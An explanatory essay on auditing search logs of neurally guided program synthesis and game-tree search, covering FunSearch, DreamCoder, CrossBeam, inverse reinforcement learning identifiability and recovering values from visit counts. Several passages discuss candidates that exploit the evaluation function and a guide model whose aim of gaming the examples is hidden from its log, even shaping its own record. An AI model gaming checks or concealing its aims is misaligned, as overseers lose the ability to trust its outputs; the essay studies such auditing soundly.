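# Auditing search traces and rejected candidates in neurally guided program synthesis

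## What a guided program search records, and what an audit asks of it

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a specification, which may be a logical formula, a function that scores programs, or a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. In neurally guided program synthesis, a neural network suggests which programs to try, and separate software tests each suggestion. Most such systems keep some record of the search as it runs, because later steps draw on earlier ones and because engineers want to find out what went wrong. An auditor might also look in that record for evidence of what the network is optimizing for.

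In synthesis from examples, a record of successes alone reveals little, because many programs can fit the same examples. Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples*, describe a user who wants "Yann LeCunn" to become "Y LeCunn", "Hugo Larochelle" to become "H Larochelle" and "Tara Sainath" to become "T Sainath". One program takes the first letter of the first word and appends the second word. Another takes the fourth letter from the end of the first word instead, and it also fits all three examples because Yann, Hugo and Tara have four letters each. Given "Yoshua Bengio", the first program returns "Y Bengio" and the second returns "s Bengio". The language behind Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes columns from examples, may contain up to 10²⁰ programs that fit a given set of one to three examples.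 A synthesizer therefore has to find programs that fit and then guess which one the user meant. It usually guesses with a ranking function, which might, for instance, give overly specific patterns a lower score.

### Proposal, check and selection

The guidance model is the neural network that proposes, ranks or edits candidate programs. The checker tests or scores each candidate. It may be a set of test cases, a proof verifier or a scoring program. The selection rule is a fixed procedure that determines which candidates the system keeps and which of them it feeds back to the guidance model.

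The guidance model and the checker are separate because a network can give high probability to a program that fails the specification. As MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 22* explains, the learned distribution therefore serves only to guide the search for a program that satisfies the specification. One common search method is beam search, which builds programs piece by piece and keeps only the *k* most likely partial programs at each stage.

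*CrossBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that starts with a pool containing the user's inputs and a few constants. The system goes through the operations of its programming language, such as joining two strings, and for each operation a neural network picks arguments from the pool, ten sets at a time. Ordinary code then runs the operation on those arguments. The system adds each new result to the pool and discards any program that gives the same result as an earlier one. The search stops when a result equals the outputs the user asked for, or when the budget runs out.

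In larger systems a language model writes whole functions, and the pool becomes an archive. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, FunSearch, from Google DeepMind. FunSearch samples two programs from its archive, favouring high scorers, and puts them into a prompt in order of score. The language model writes the next version in the series, and an evaluator runs it. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or return invalid output, and stores the rest in the archive with their scores. With about a million samples it found, among other things, a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of vectors, with entries counted modulo 3, in which no three sum to zero.

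### What the record holds and what it leaves out

A record of such a search can contain four kinds of entry. A proposal is the candidate itself, ideally with the prompt that produced it. A ranking is a number or an order attached to candidates, such as a probability from the guidance model, which reflects that model's choices, or a test score, which reflects the checker's. A rejection records that a candidate failed the checker, lost to a rival or was removed by the selection rule. A library update is a change to the library of reusable functions or lemmas that some systems extend as they solve tasks. The record reflects the network most directly in a system such as DreamCoder, which tries programs roughly in the order of the probabilities that its network implies.

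*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses "search trace" to mean the full record of a run: the generated programs, their scores, the feedback from executing them, parent-child links, prompts, model choices and intermediate artifacts. The paper's dataset, EvoTrace, sorts these into six kinds of object, each with a stated reason for keeping it. It keeps the exact prompts so that researchers can send them to a model again, and the error messages because a score alone doesn't show how a program failed. None of the six kinds covers library updates, so the term must be broadened to include them before it fits systems that build libraries.

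An auditor has to ask whether the trace is complete, whether it accurately represents the search, and whether it is evidence about an objective. A trace can do well on one criterion and badly on the others.

Archives are often incomplete by design, because they exist to supply good material for the next prompt. FunSearch never stores incorrect programs. It also divides its archive into separate populations, called islands, and periodically empties the worse half of the islands. Accounts of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's later system of the same type, differ on the details. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs of top rank go back into the database. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes new programs entering the database with their results, after which the database ranks them and deletes some if it is full. On either account,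 an auditor who opens the archive at the end finds mainly programs that survived selection. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents a system with a fixed-size archive that also rejects candidates too similar to existing code.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a different kind of filter. A second AI agent reviews the candidates and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function, so only validated programs reach the database. This is sensible engineering, but the rejected programs are among those an auditor would most want to read, and they are unavailable unless the designers log them somewhere else.

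The number of marked rejections in EvoTrace depends on what each system records. Of its 10,672 programs, 1,708 are marked as rejected, all from GEPA. The other three systems contributed 8,535 programs with no marked rejections, even though one of them, ShinkaEvolve, filters candidates for novelty. Those searches may still have had failures, but an auditor would have to reconstruct them from the stored scores and error messages, and could not recover candidates that a system dropped before logging them.

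A record or an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output, rather than merely being plausible. When the surrounding code automatically writes an entry, such as a score or a parent link, the main threat to faithfulness is an ordinary software bug. The model writes other entries itself, in prose. According to *ThetaEvolve*, the language model in systems like AlphaEvolve answers each prompt with a chain of reasoning followed by its edits to the code. The pipeline in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* stores summaries and ideas for improvement beside each program. A stored summary might give speed as the reason for an edit when the model was copying a pattern from its prompt, so even a complete trace could be unfaithful.

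### Three senses of "objective"

Even with a complete and faithful trace, "optimizing for" could refer to three things. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusted the guidance model's weights to increase. The checker's criterion is what the checker rewards during the search. The implied objective is the aim that best explains the guidance model's recorded choices, and it may differ from the other two.

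Existing systems separate the model's training objective from the test applied to candidates. Vijayakumar and colleagues trained their network to predict, for each rule of the programming language's grammar, the ranking score of the best program to which that rule could lead, while the search itself guarantees agreement with the examples. CrossBeam's training objective is the likelihood of the argument lists that build a known solution, but its checker tests only whether the outputs match. FunSearch separates the two completely, since its language model is frozen and the evaluator's score never changes the weights. Scores still climb over a run because the selection rule keeps placing high-scoring programs in the prompt. Rising scores in the trace therefore don't prove that the model itself is optimizing for the score.

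The checker's criterion can also differ from what the user wanted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, mentions candidates that get a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected data type. Such a candidate is a scoring exploit, meaning that it scores well through a gap in the checker without doing the intended task.

### An invented case: sorting a list

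The evidence in a trace can be counted in a small invented case. The task is to sort a list, and the user gives two examples: [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3], and [5, 4] should become [4, 5]. Some candidates are general programs, which apply one procedure to any list, such as sort(x) or reverse(x). Others are hard-coded answer tables. One such table returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2] and [4, 5] for [5, 4], so it passes both examples, but it returns nothing for any other list.

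An auditor knows that one of two guidance models, G or T, guided a search, but not which one. Guide G searches for programs that work on every list, and it proposes general programs 90% of the time and lookup tables 10% of the time. Guide T searches for any program that passes the examples it is given, and it proposes each kind half the time.

The log holds ten rejected candidates and then the accepted program, sort(x). Six of the rejected candidates are general programs with wrong answers; reverse(x), for example, turns [3, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 3]. The remaining four are tables. They pass both visible examples and fail a third that the checker held back. (A limit on program length could have dropped them too.)

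If each proposal is an independent draw and the two guides are equally good at writing general programs, only a candidate's kind helps show which guide proposed it. The probability of a log under each guide is then a product with one factor per candidate, and the ratio of the two products measures how strongly the log supports one guide over the other.

| Evidence | Probability under G | Probability under T | Ratio |
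|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted program | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 for G |
| Ten rejections | 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0000531 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.000977 | 18.4 to 1 for T |
| All eleven candidates | 0.9⁷ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0000478 | 0.5¹¹ ≈ 0.000488 | 10.2 to 1 for T |

Each general program favours G by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each table favours T by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The six general failures together favour G by 1.8⁶, about 34. The four tables favour T by 5⁴, or 625, and 625 divided by 34 gives the 18.4 in the table. The accepted program is also general, which divides that ratio by 1.8 and leaves about 10.2 in favour of T. An auditor who started at even odds should end about 91% confident that T ran the search, even though the delivered program is exactly what G should produce.

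Gaps in the log can reverse this result even when the search is the same. Suppose the system kept one entry for all candidates with identical outputs, as CrossBeam does with its pool. The four tables give the same outputs on all three lists, so they would shrink to a single entry. If the six general failures all give different outputs, the log now contains seven general programs and one table, and an auditor who treated it as complete would compute 1.8⁷/5, or about 12 to 1 in favour of G.

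The figure of 1.8 applies when sort(x) is treated as one draw from the guide. But if the checker rejects every table, the accepted program will be a general one whichever guide is used. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and an auditor who sees only accepted programs learns nothing about the guide from the kind of program accepted.

Now add a guide S that shares T's aim of passing the visible examples by any means, but proposes 90% general programs and 10% tables, like G. Perhaps it learned in training that checkers tend to reject tables. The log above has probability 0.0000478 under both S and G, and any other log would also have equal probabilities under the two guides, because they match factor by factor. The ratio would still be exactly 1 after ten thousand more entries, so reading the log doesn't change the auditor's odds of S against G.

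The 10 to 1 result therefore concerns what a network tends to propose. Inferring its aim requires an assumption about how a given aim affects proposals, which the log does not contain. An auditor could also make the opposite error, because a weak network whose training data were full of lookup tables might make the same kinds of proposals as T without aiming to game the examples.

### Many objectives fit the same choices

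The difficulty with S is an instance of a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) began by characterizing the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, which typically has many members. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore call the reward "only partially identifiable" and work out how large the ambiguity is under the most common models of how agents behave.

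Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant, changes only the units. A reward that is the same for every action also fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. They call these cases representational, and use "experimental unidentifiability" for two rewards that differ in substance but make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the agent was observed. They show that an experimenter can remove this second kind by observing the agent in other environments, and that a few well-chosen ones are enough if the experimenter can choose freely.

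Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the ambiguity an exact form. Their agent is in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and collects a reward *f*(*s*, *a*). It discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and it also gets a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choices varied, so it takes better actions more often without always taking the best one. For a guided search, the state would be roughly the prompt together with the archive, and the action would be the candidate. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) the probability that this leads to state *s*′. Then for any function *v* whatever, the reward

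*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

with the sum running over all next states *s*′, makes exactly the observed behaviour optimal. The function *v* is the total the agent expects to collect from each state onward, and observation puts no limit on it. With *n* states there are *n* numbers that an observer can fill in at will, even with perfect knowledge of π. In ordinary terms, an agent may like an action for itself or for where it leads, and its choices do not say which. A guidance model that proposes a mediocre program because it scores that program highly can behave exactly like one that proposes it for its effect on the next prompt. The possibility that a model might shape its own record on purpose begins here.

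If γ is zero, so that the agent ignores the future, the formula leaves only one free constant per state. G's and S's choices then both imply that a general program is valued above a table by λ log 9, about 2.2λ, while T's choices imply no preference. This describes S fairly within this one search, because tables fail and S favours candidates that pass. G and S would differ only where tables succeed. Similarly, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, fixes the reward up to a constant. For the sorting task, the obvious experiment is to remove the held-out example, let the guide learn from the new results, and see whether tables become more common.

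That experiment works if S avoids tables because it expects them to fail, but not if S avoids them out of habit or fails to notice that the checker has changed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) address this harder case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, and prove that for every behaviour and every reward, some planner connects the two. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour is enough to prove this. Watching the agent in more environments need not help, because the planner is unknown too.

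Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such contrived planners either, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the agent has no goals and its planner outputs whatever the agent does. In another, the agent is rewarded for doing whatever it does. Any sensible account also has a rival of about equal complexity in which the agent has the opposite goals and plans against them. Their subject was human preferences, but the argument does not depend on the agent being human. They conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions from outside the observations. For a guidance model, the training objective is one possible source of these assumptions.

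More recent work tries to measure the ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained language models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing each model's output before and after training. Their method yields a probability distribution over rewards, which is wide when many rewards fit. They added data in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. A fresh model trained with the reward inferred after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken, off-topic text, but the rewards from later rounds cut toxicity about as well as the real classifier did. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra weight to the hardest comparisons and proved that the added constraints shrink the set of rewards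 that fit. Their "failures" are pairs of outputs that the inferred reward misjudges or scores almost equally, so the result does not carry over directly to candidates that a checker rejected.

Both groups could check their answers because they had chosen the true reward themselves. Both also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If such assumptions are false, the distribution may narrow to the wrong reward. For example, the same kind of inference run on S's proposals in the sorting search would become steadily more confident in G's preferences. *IR³* (2026), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to models that exploit their reward, notes that the technique has seen limited use for auditing language models after the fact.

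All of these methods start from observed choices, so they miss any candidate that the guidance model never proposed. When the network of Vijayakumar and colleagues predicts a poor score for a branch of the search, the system can skip that branch, and its programs are never generated or checked. Shi and colleagues note that their search is not guaranteed to eventually cover every program. Candidates can also be missing by chance. A typical run in EvoTrace produces about 100 programs. If a model proposes some kind of program 1% of the time, independently at each step, a run of that length has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. If the model would propose that kind only under a different checker, a longer run with the present one will not produce it.

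## DreamCoder: when the log follows from the network's probabilities

In DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021), the neural network has almost no direct control over what the search records. The network reads a task once and outputs a table of probabilities, and ordinary code turns that table into a list of programs to try. The system starts with a set of programming tasks and a small base language. From these it learns a library of functions that shorten the solutions and trains the network to speed up the search for solutions.

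### Waking, abstraction and dreaming

DreamCoder works in cycles of three phases. In the waking phase, it picks a random batch of tasks and searches for programs that solve them. Its guidance model, the recognition network, assigns a probability to every possible program for a task. The search tries programs in decreasing order of probability until time runs out, and the checker runs each one on the task's examples. For each task, the system keeps up to five solutions, those with the highest posterior probability.

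The posterior probability of a program is its probability given the examples. Take a program ρ, a task *x*, a library *D*, and weights θ that control how often each library function appears. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(ρ|*x*, *D*, θ) ∝ *P*(*x*|ρ) *P*(ρ|*D*, θ).

For tasks specified by input-output examples, the first factor on the right is 1 if the program produces every required output and 0 otherwise. The second factor is the prior, which tends to be higher for programs built from fewer pieces.

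The abstraction phase extends the library by rewriting the stored solutions in equivalent forms, looking for fragments they share, and turning useful ones into new functions. In one example, the system had solved "double every number in a list" and "subtract one from every number" with two long recursive programs. Each program had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, including one that exposed a common part, the standard function *map*, which applies an operation to each element of a list.

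The dreaming phase trains the recognition network on pairs of tasks and solutions. According to *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the system, half of these are "replays" and half are "fantasies". Replays are tasks that the system solved while waking. For a fantasy, the system draws a random program from the library, runs it to obtain a new task, and then looks for the most probable program that solves that task. From 109 list-processing tasks, the system built a library of about 20 functions. It first learned to filter a list, then to find the maximum, then the *n*th largest element, and finally to sort. The sorting program needs five function calls with the learned library and 32 in the base language.

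*Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth, 2023) notes that DreamCoder trains a new network from scratch whenever the library changes. Traces from before and after a library change therefore come from different networks, so an auditor should not pool them.

### What training rewards

The simplest version of the network's objective comes from DreamCoder's predecessor, EC². Ellis, Morales and colleagues, in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, train a network *q* to maximize the average over tasks of

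Σ *P*(ρ|*x*) log *q*(ρ|*x*),

where the sum runs over programs and *P*(ρ|*x*) is the true posterior. For any one task, this sum equals −*H*(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*q*). The first term, *H*(*P*), is the entropy of the posterior, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* is from *P*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best possible network therefore outputs the posterior itself. Training on random programs has the same optimum, because drawing programs from the prior and running them produces each task's possible solutions in exactly the proportions of the posterior.

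DreamCoder instead maximizes the average of log *Q*(ρ\*|*x*), where ρ\* is the single solution with the highest posterior probability. This average reaches its maximum of zero when *Q* always gives ρ\* a probability of 1, so the ideal network would give no probability to other correct programs. Ellis and colleagues chose this objective because many programs are trivial variants of each other, such as 1 + (1 + 1) and (1 + 1) + 1, and a search that tries them all wastes time.

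Both objectives reward predicting solutions to individual tasks, and neither includes a term for how the library will grow or what the search will record.

### From the table to the trace

The network outputs a table of probabilities rather than a list of programs. Each entry gives the probability that a particular library function, or a variable, fills a given argument slot of a given parent function. The probability of the program 9 + *a* × *a* is the product of five entries: the probabilities of starting with +, of 9 as the first argument of +, of × as its second argument, and of a variable in each of the two slots of ×. This is a bigram model, because each choice depends only on the immediate parent and the slot.

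The format limits the probabilities that even a perfectly trained network can assign to programs. Suppose the solution to a task is 1 + (1 + 1). The table has only one entry for + as the second argument of +. If that entry is *r*, and the rest of the probability for the slot goes to the number 1, then the solution has probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most 1/4. At that maximum, *r* is 1/2, and the shorter program 1 + 1 has probability 1/2. The search therefore tries 1 + 1 first, and the checker rejects it. An auditor might take this rejected candidate for a mistake by the network, but no value of *r* would make the search try the solution first.

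Once the table exists, the order of search follows from it. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues, 2021) proves that its algorithm, Heap Search, lists every program exactly once, from most to least probable. The older A\* algorithm lists the same programs in the same order and differs only in speed. Some other methods search in bands, finishing all programs above one probability limit before lowering it, so the order within a band depends on the search code.

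Let *c* be the probability of the last program that the search tried. Apart from ties at the cut-off, the rejected candidates are exactly the programs for which

*Q*(ρ|*x*) ≥ *c* and *P*(*x*|ρ) = 0.

Anyone who has the table, the library and the examples can regenerate this list. The trace adds only the cut-off and perhaps the order of ties. The cut-off reflects the time limit and the speed of the machine.

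Storing the table instead of the log saves a lot of space. DreamCoder's list-processing language has 20 base functions and constants, and learning adds about 20 more, for a library of roughly 40. If no function takes more than three arguments, the table has at most 41 × 42 × 3 entries, or about 5,000. In a comparison without a network, Ellis and colleagues enumerated up to 400 million programs per task in 24 hours. At that rate, a ten-minute search would try about 2.8 million programs. Nearly all of them would fail, and logging them would add little information to the 5,000 numbers in the table.

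Such a log is still useful for checking the software. If the recomputed list differs from the stored one, the code has a bug, or someone has changed the table or the log.

DreamCoder's log also has to be read differently from that of the invented sorting search, where an auditor could count independent draws. An enumerator tries each program once, so the network's preferences affect the order of the programs but not their counts. Even when a search does sample, the counts may not match the network's probabilities. Fijalkow and colleagues show that the sampler with the fewest expected tries draws programs in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, because sampling from the original probabilities repeats programs too often. If the network gives one program nine times the probability of another, that sampler's log will contain it about three times as often.

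### A preference without its reason

The table shows which programs the network predicts will work, but reveals little about why. Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which they trained four networks to write sums. Two learned the full posterior and two learned the single best program. Within each pair, one used the bigram table and the other a simpler "unigram" output, which gives each function one probability regardless of its parent. The results come from 500 programs sampled from each network.

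| Training target | Output | Grouped to the right | Adding zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | Unigram | 63.0% | 37.4% |
| Full posterior | Bigram | 55.8% | 31.9% |
| Best program | Unigram | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| Best program | Bigram | 97.9% | 2.5% |

The last network almost always writes 1 + (1 + 1) and hardly ever (1 + 1) + 1, though both forms give the same answer. The objective rewards settling on one form, but which one depends on the random starting weights, and other starting weights led to networks that group to the left. An auditor who saw only this network's log might wrongly conclude that grouping to the right works better in this domain.

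The column on adding zero is just as easy to misread. The third network has the lowest figure because it learned never to write a zero at all. Its unigram output cannot forbid zero in one place and allow it in another. The fourth network learned the intended rule, that adding zero is pointless, even though its figure is higher. An auditor could tell the two apart with a task whose solution needs a zero somewhere other than in a sum.

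### Measuring the departure from the posterior

In a small enough grammar, an auditor can compute the true posterior and compare the network with it. Fijalkow and colleagues use a grammar with two rules, each with probability 1/2: a program is either the input *x* or a function *f* applied to another program. A program with *n* applications of *f* therefore has prior probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If *f* reverses a list and the task is to turn [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1], any program with an odd number of reversals solves it. Their priors, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, sum to 1/3, so dividing by 1/3 gives posteriors of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on.

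A bigram table for this grammar has two free numbers: the probability of starting with a reversal and the probability of following one reversal with another. In the table closest to the posterior, they are 1 and 0.4. Suppose the trained network sets them to 0.9 and 0.5.

| Program | True posterior | Closest table | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| One reversal | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
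| Two reversals | 0 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Three reversals | 0.188 | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| Four or more | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.113 |

The divergence KL(*P*‖*q*) is 0.74 bits for the network and 0.54 bits for the closest table. The format accounts for most of the network's divergence because it cannot express "an odd number", and the network accounts for only the remaining 0.20 bits. Of these, 0.15 come from the 10% chance of leaving the list unchanged. The calculation shows where the network's error is but not its cause, which could be short training, unsuitable data or something else.

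This grammar is simple enough for exact sums. For other grammars, the auditor would list all programs up to some size, run them on the examples, and divide the prior probability of each successful program by the total for all successful ones. The combined prior of the unlisted programs limits the error from stopping early. In this grammar, for instance, programs with ten or more reversals have a combined prior probability of 1/1,024.

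The auditor also has to know which objective the designers used. A DreamCoder network is meant to put all its probability on the single best program ρ\*, here one reversal. An ideal network would have an infinite divergence from the full posterior, because it gives no probability to three reversals, a program that also works. The right measure for a DreamCoder network is −log₂ *Q*(ρ\*|*x*), which is zero for an ideal network and about 1.15 bits for the one in the table.

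For larger grammars, EC² allows a comparison that takes less computation. In each cycle, it searches every task twice, once in order of the prior's probabilities and once in order of the network's. Any difference between the two lists comes from the network, though it may be what good training should produce.

### The score behind each library addition

An explicit formula decides what enters DreamCoder's library. The abstraction phase looks for the library *D* with the highest value of

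log *P*(*D*) + max over θ of [ Σₓ log Σ *P*(*x*|ρ) *P*(ρ′|*D*, θ) + log *P*(θ|*D*) − |θ|₀ ].

The outer sum runs over tasks and the inner one over the stored solutions ρ to each task. ρ′ is each solution's most probable rewriting in terms of the new library. The term log *P*(*D*) subtracts λ, a constant the designers set, for each unit of code in the library. The term log *P*(θ|*D*) is a prior on the weights, and |θ|₀ subtracts one point per weight. A new function therefore improves the score only if the gain from shortening the solutions exceeds the penalty for storing the function.

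A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. The program (1 + 1) × (5 + 5) has seven components. A new function *double* shortens it to double(1) × double(5), which has five. If the library has 20 equally likely components, the original program's negative log-probability is 7 × ln 20, or about 21.0. Adding *double* makes 21 components, and the new version's is 5 × ln 21, or about 15.2. The saving is about 5.7. The definition *x* + *x* has three components, so it adds a penalty of 3λ, and the extra weight adds 1. Leaving aside the prior on the weights, this one program is enough to justify adding *double* if λ is below about 1.6. The threshold is higher if other programs can use *double* too.

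Because the score is a sum over tasks, an auditor can delete one function, recompute the score, and see which tasks justified including that function. A library written by a language model, such as the theorem prover LEGO-Prover's, doesn't come with this kind of account. Even in DreamCoder, it is harder to explain why a function is missing, because the search over libraries is approximate and may never have scored it.

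The network's probabilities do not appear in the formula, but they affect its input. A solution can influence the library only if the search finds it before time runs out, and the network sets the order of search. This is the network's only influence in a waking phase, because the choice of which five solutions to keep depends on the posterior under the current library. When Ellis and colleagues ran the system with and without the network, the runs with it ended with deeper libraries, in which more functions build on earlier ones. Across domains, deeper libraries were also associated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79).

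The formula can also build an elegant library without a network. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues turned off the recognition network and gave the system 20 introductory programming tasks. The base language contained only recursion and a few operations from the Lisp language of 1959. After about five days on 64 processors, the system had solved all 20 tasks and built a library of 11 functions. It first invented *fold*, which reduces a list to a single result, then *unfold*, which builds a list from a starting value, and defined the other recursive functions in terms of these two. EC² built 14 less general functions from the same tasks and failed on the harder ones. An auditor who saw only the library of 11 might wrongly attribute the generality of its functions to a network.

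In DreamDecompiler, a variant by Palmarini and colleagues, a function scores well if the network is often likely to use it and if it accounts for much of the difficulty of writing the solutions the network ranks highest. Difficulty is measured as −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the network assigns. If a program has probability 1/1,024, its difficulty is 10 bits, and a function with probability 1/16 that appears in it twice accounts for 8 of them. A formula still determines each addition to the library, but it now includes the network's probabilities, so the additions are evidence about the network. If the network gives every component the same probability, the score reduces to a function's size times a weighted count of its uses, which is close to ordinary compression.

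The two systems differed only in the code that updates the library. An auditor could therefore run both updates on the same set of solutions and attribute any difference to the change in score. The comparison would be cleanest for a single update, because different libraries soon lead to different searches. Using the network in the library update also improved results in most domains. The main version of DreamDecompiler did 13.25% better than DreamCoder on held-out list-processing tasks where the gap was widest, although the two were about equal on text editing.

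### Guides that score branches or combine results

The neural-guided deductive search of Vijayakumar and colleagues builds only programs that fit the examples, so it has no failures to log. The network instead influences which branches the search skips. A separate controller uses the predicted scores to decide which branches to explore. One version explores every branch whose predicted score is within a fixed margin of the best. Another explores the most promising branch first and moves to the next only if its predicted score is better than that of the worst program already found. In the designers' chosen configuration, the search explored about half of all branches.

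In one failure, the task was to extract the first number from a comma-separated list of coordinates. The network predicted a much higher score for joining pieces of text than for copying a single piece, so the search explored only the joining branch. It returned a program that used fixed character positions and failed on other inputs. Vijayakumar and colleagues found this often when the output contained punctuation, which the network treated as a strong sign that joining was needed. A list of finished programs would show only joins. To expose the bias, the log must hold the predicted score of every branch, including skipped ones, along with the controller's decision and the best score actually found. An auditor can find the best score for a skipped branch by running the full search without the network. The designers did much the same to make their training data, which records that score for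 about 400,000 search decisions.

CrossBeam, the system of Shi and colleagues, runs its network again for every operation, and the probabilities depend on everything in the pool at that moment, so there is no single table to store. It also chooses arguments randomly. During testing, it draws up to 100 argument lists per operation until it has ten results that are new to the pool. This close guidance made the search more efficient. Within 50,000 candidates, CrossBeam solved 62% more string tasks than BUSTLE, an earlier system whose network only ranks results. But it also means an early random draw can change all the later probabilities.

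A usable CrossBeam log therefore needs the state of the pool at each step, the operation, the probabilities of the argument lists, every list drawn (including those whose results were already in the pool), and the random seed. Because the pool only grows, the log can keep one ordered copy and record the pool's size at each step. Shi and colleagues store CrossBeam's training examples this way.

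## AlphaZero and KataGo: reading preferences from search-tree statistics

DreamCoder's log adds little to its network's table of probabilities, because that table fixes the order of search in advance. In programs that play board games, the log also depends on what the search found along the way, because the search runs the network again at every new position and spends more effort where the results look promising. Ordinary code computes every number in the log by a published formula, and an auditor can invert that formula to estimate the value the search assigned to a move it rejected.

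Most of the relevant research concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind system for chess, Go and shogi, and KataGo, an open-source Go program. Both trained in much the same way, by playing against themselves. Their candidates are moves, and the guidance model is a network with two output heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates who will win from the current position. The rules determine the result at the end of a game, but a search seldom gets that far, so it usually relies on the value head's estimate instead of a checker.

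### Monte Carlo tree search with a network

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. For each move *a* in a position, it stores the prior *P*(*a*), the policy head's probability for the move; the visit count *N*(*a*), the number of times the search has tried the move; and *Q*(*a*), the mean value of the positions those tries reached.

The search works in rounds, each starting from the current position. It walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest score:

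*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here Σ*N* is the total visits to all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant set by the designers. When the walk leaves the tree, the search adds the new position and runs the network on it. It then goes back up the path, adds 1 to each visit count, and averages the new value into each *Q*.

The second part of the score is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search tries that move. When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero chooses its move by visit count, without using *Q* directly. Training adjusts the policy head to match the visit counts and the value head to predict the result of the game.

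A visit count combines the probability the network assigned to a move before the search with how well the move scored during the search. An auditor has to separate the two to determine the search's preferences.

### Recovering values from visit counts

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how the search combines them. They define a move's visit share as

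share(*a*) = (1 + *N*(*a*)) / (|*A*| + Σ*N*),

where |*A*| is the number of legal moves and the extra visit per move avoids division by zero. As the search runs, the shares approach the distribution *y* that maximizes

Σ *q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ KL(*P*‖*y*), with λ = *c*√(Σ*N*) / (|*A*| + Σ*N*).

The sum is the average value of a move picked at random according to *y*. The other term penalizes departures from the prior, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that measured how far DreamCoder's network was from the true posterior. λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so a longer search relies more on the values and less on the prior.

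At the maximum, share(*a*) = λ*P*(*a*) / (α − *q*(*a*)), where α is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Solving for the value gives

*q*(*a*) = α − λ *P*(*a*) / share(*a*).

The term after the minus sign is exactly the exploration bonus. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit reduces that move's bonus, so the scores end up roughly equal. α is that common score, and a move's value is α minus its bonus.

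Suppose a position has three legal moves, the constant *c* is 1, and the log records 97 visits. Then λ is √97/100, or about 0.0985.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Share | Bonus | Value below the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 69 | 0.70 | 0.084 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.148 | 0.063 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.014 |

Move B has about twice as many visits as move C because its prior is higher, even though its implied value is lower. If all three moves had equal values, their visit shares would equal their priors. Instead, A's share is above its prior, C's equals its prior, and B's is below its prior. An auditor who doesn't know *c* can still rank the moves by the ratio of prior to visit share, since *c* affects only the size of the gaps between their implied values.

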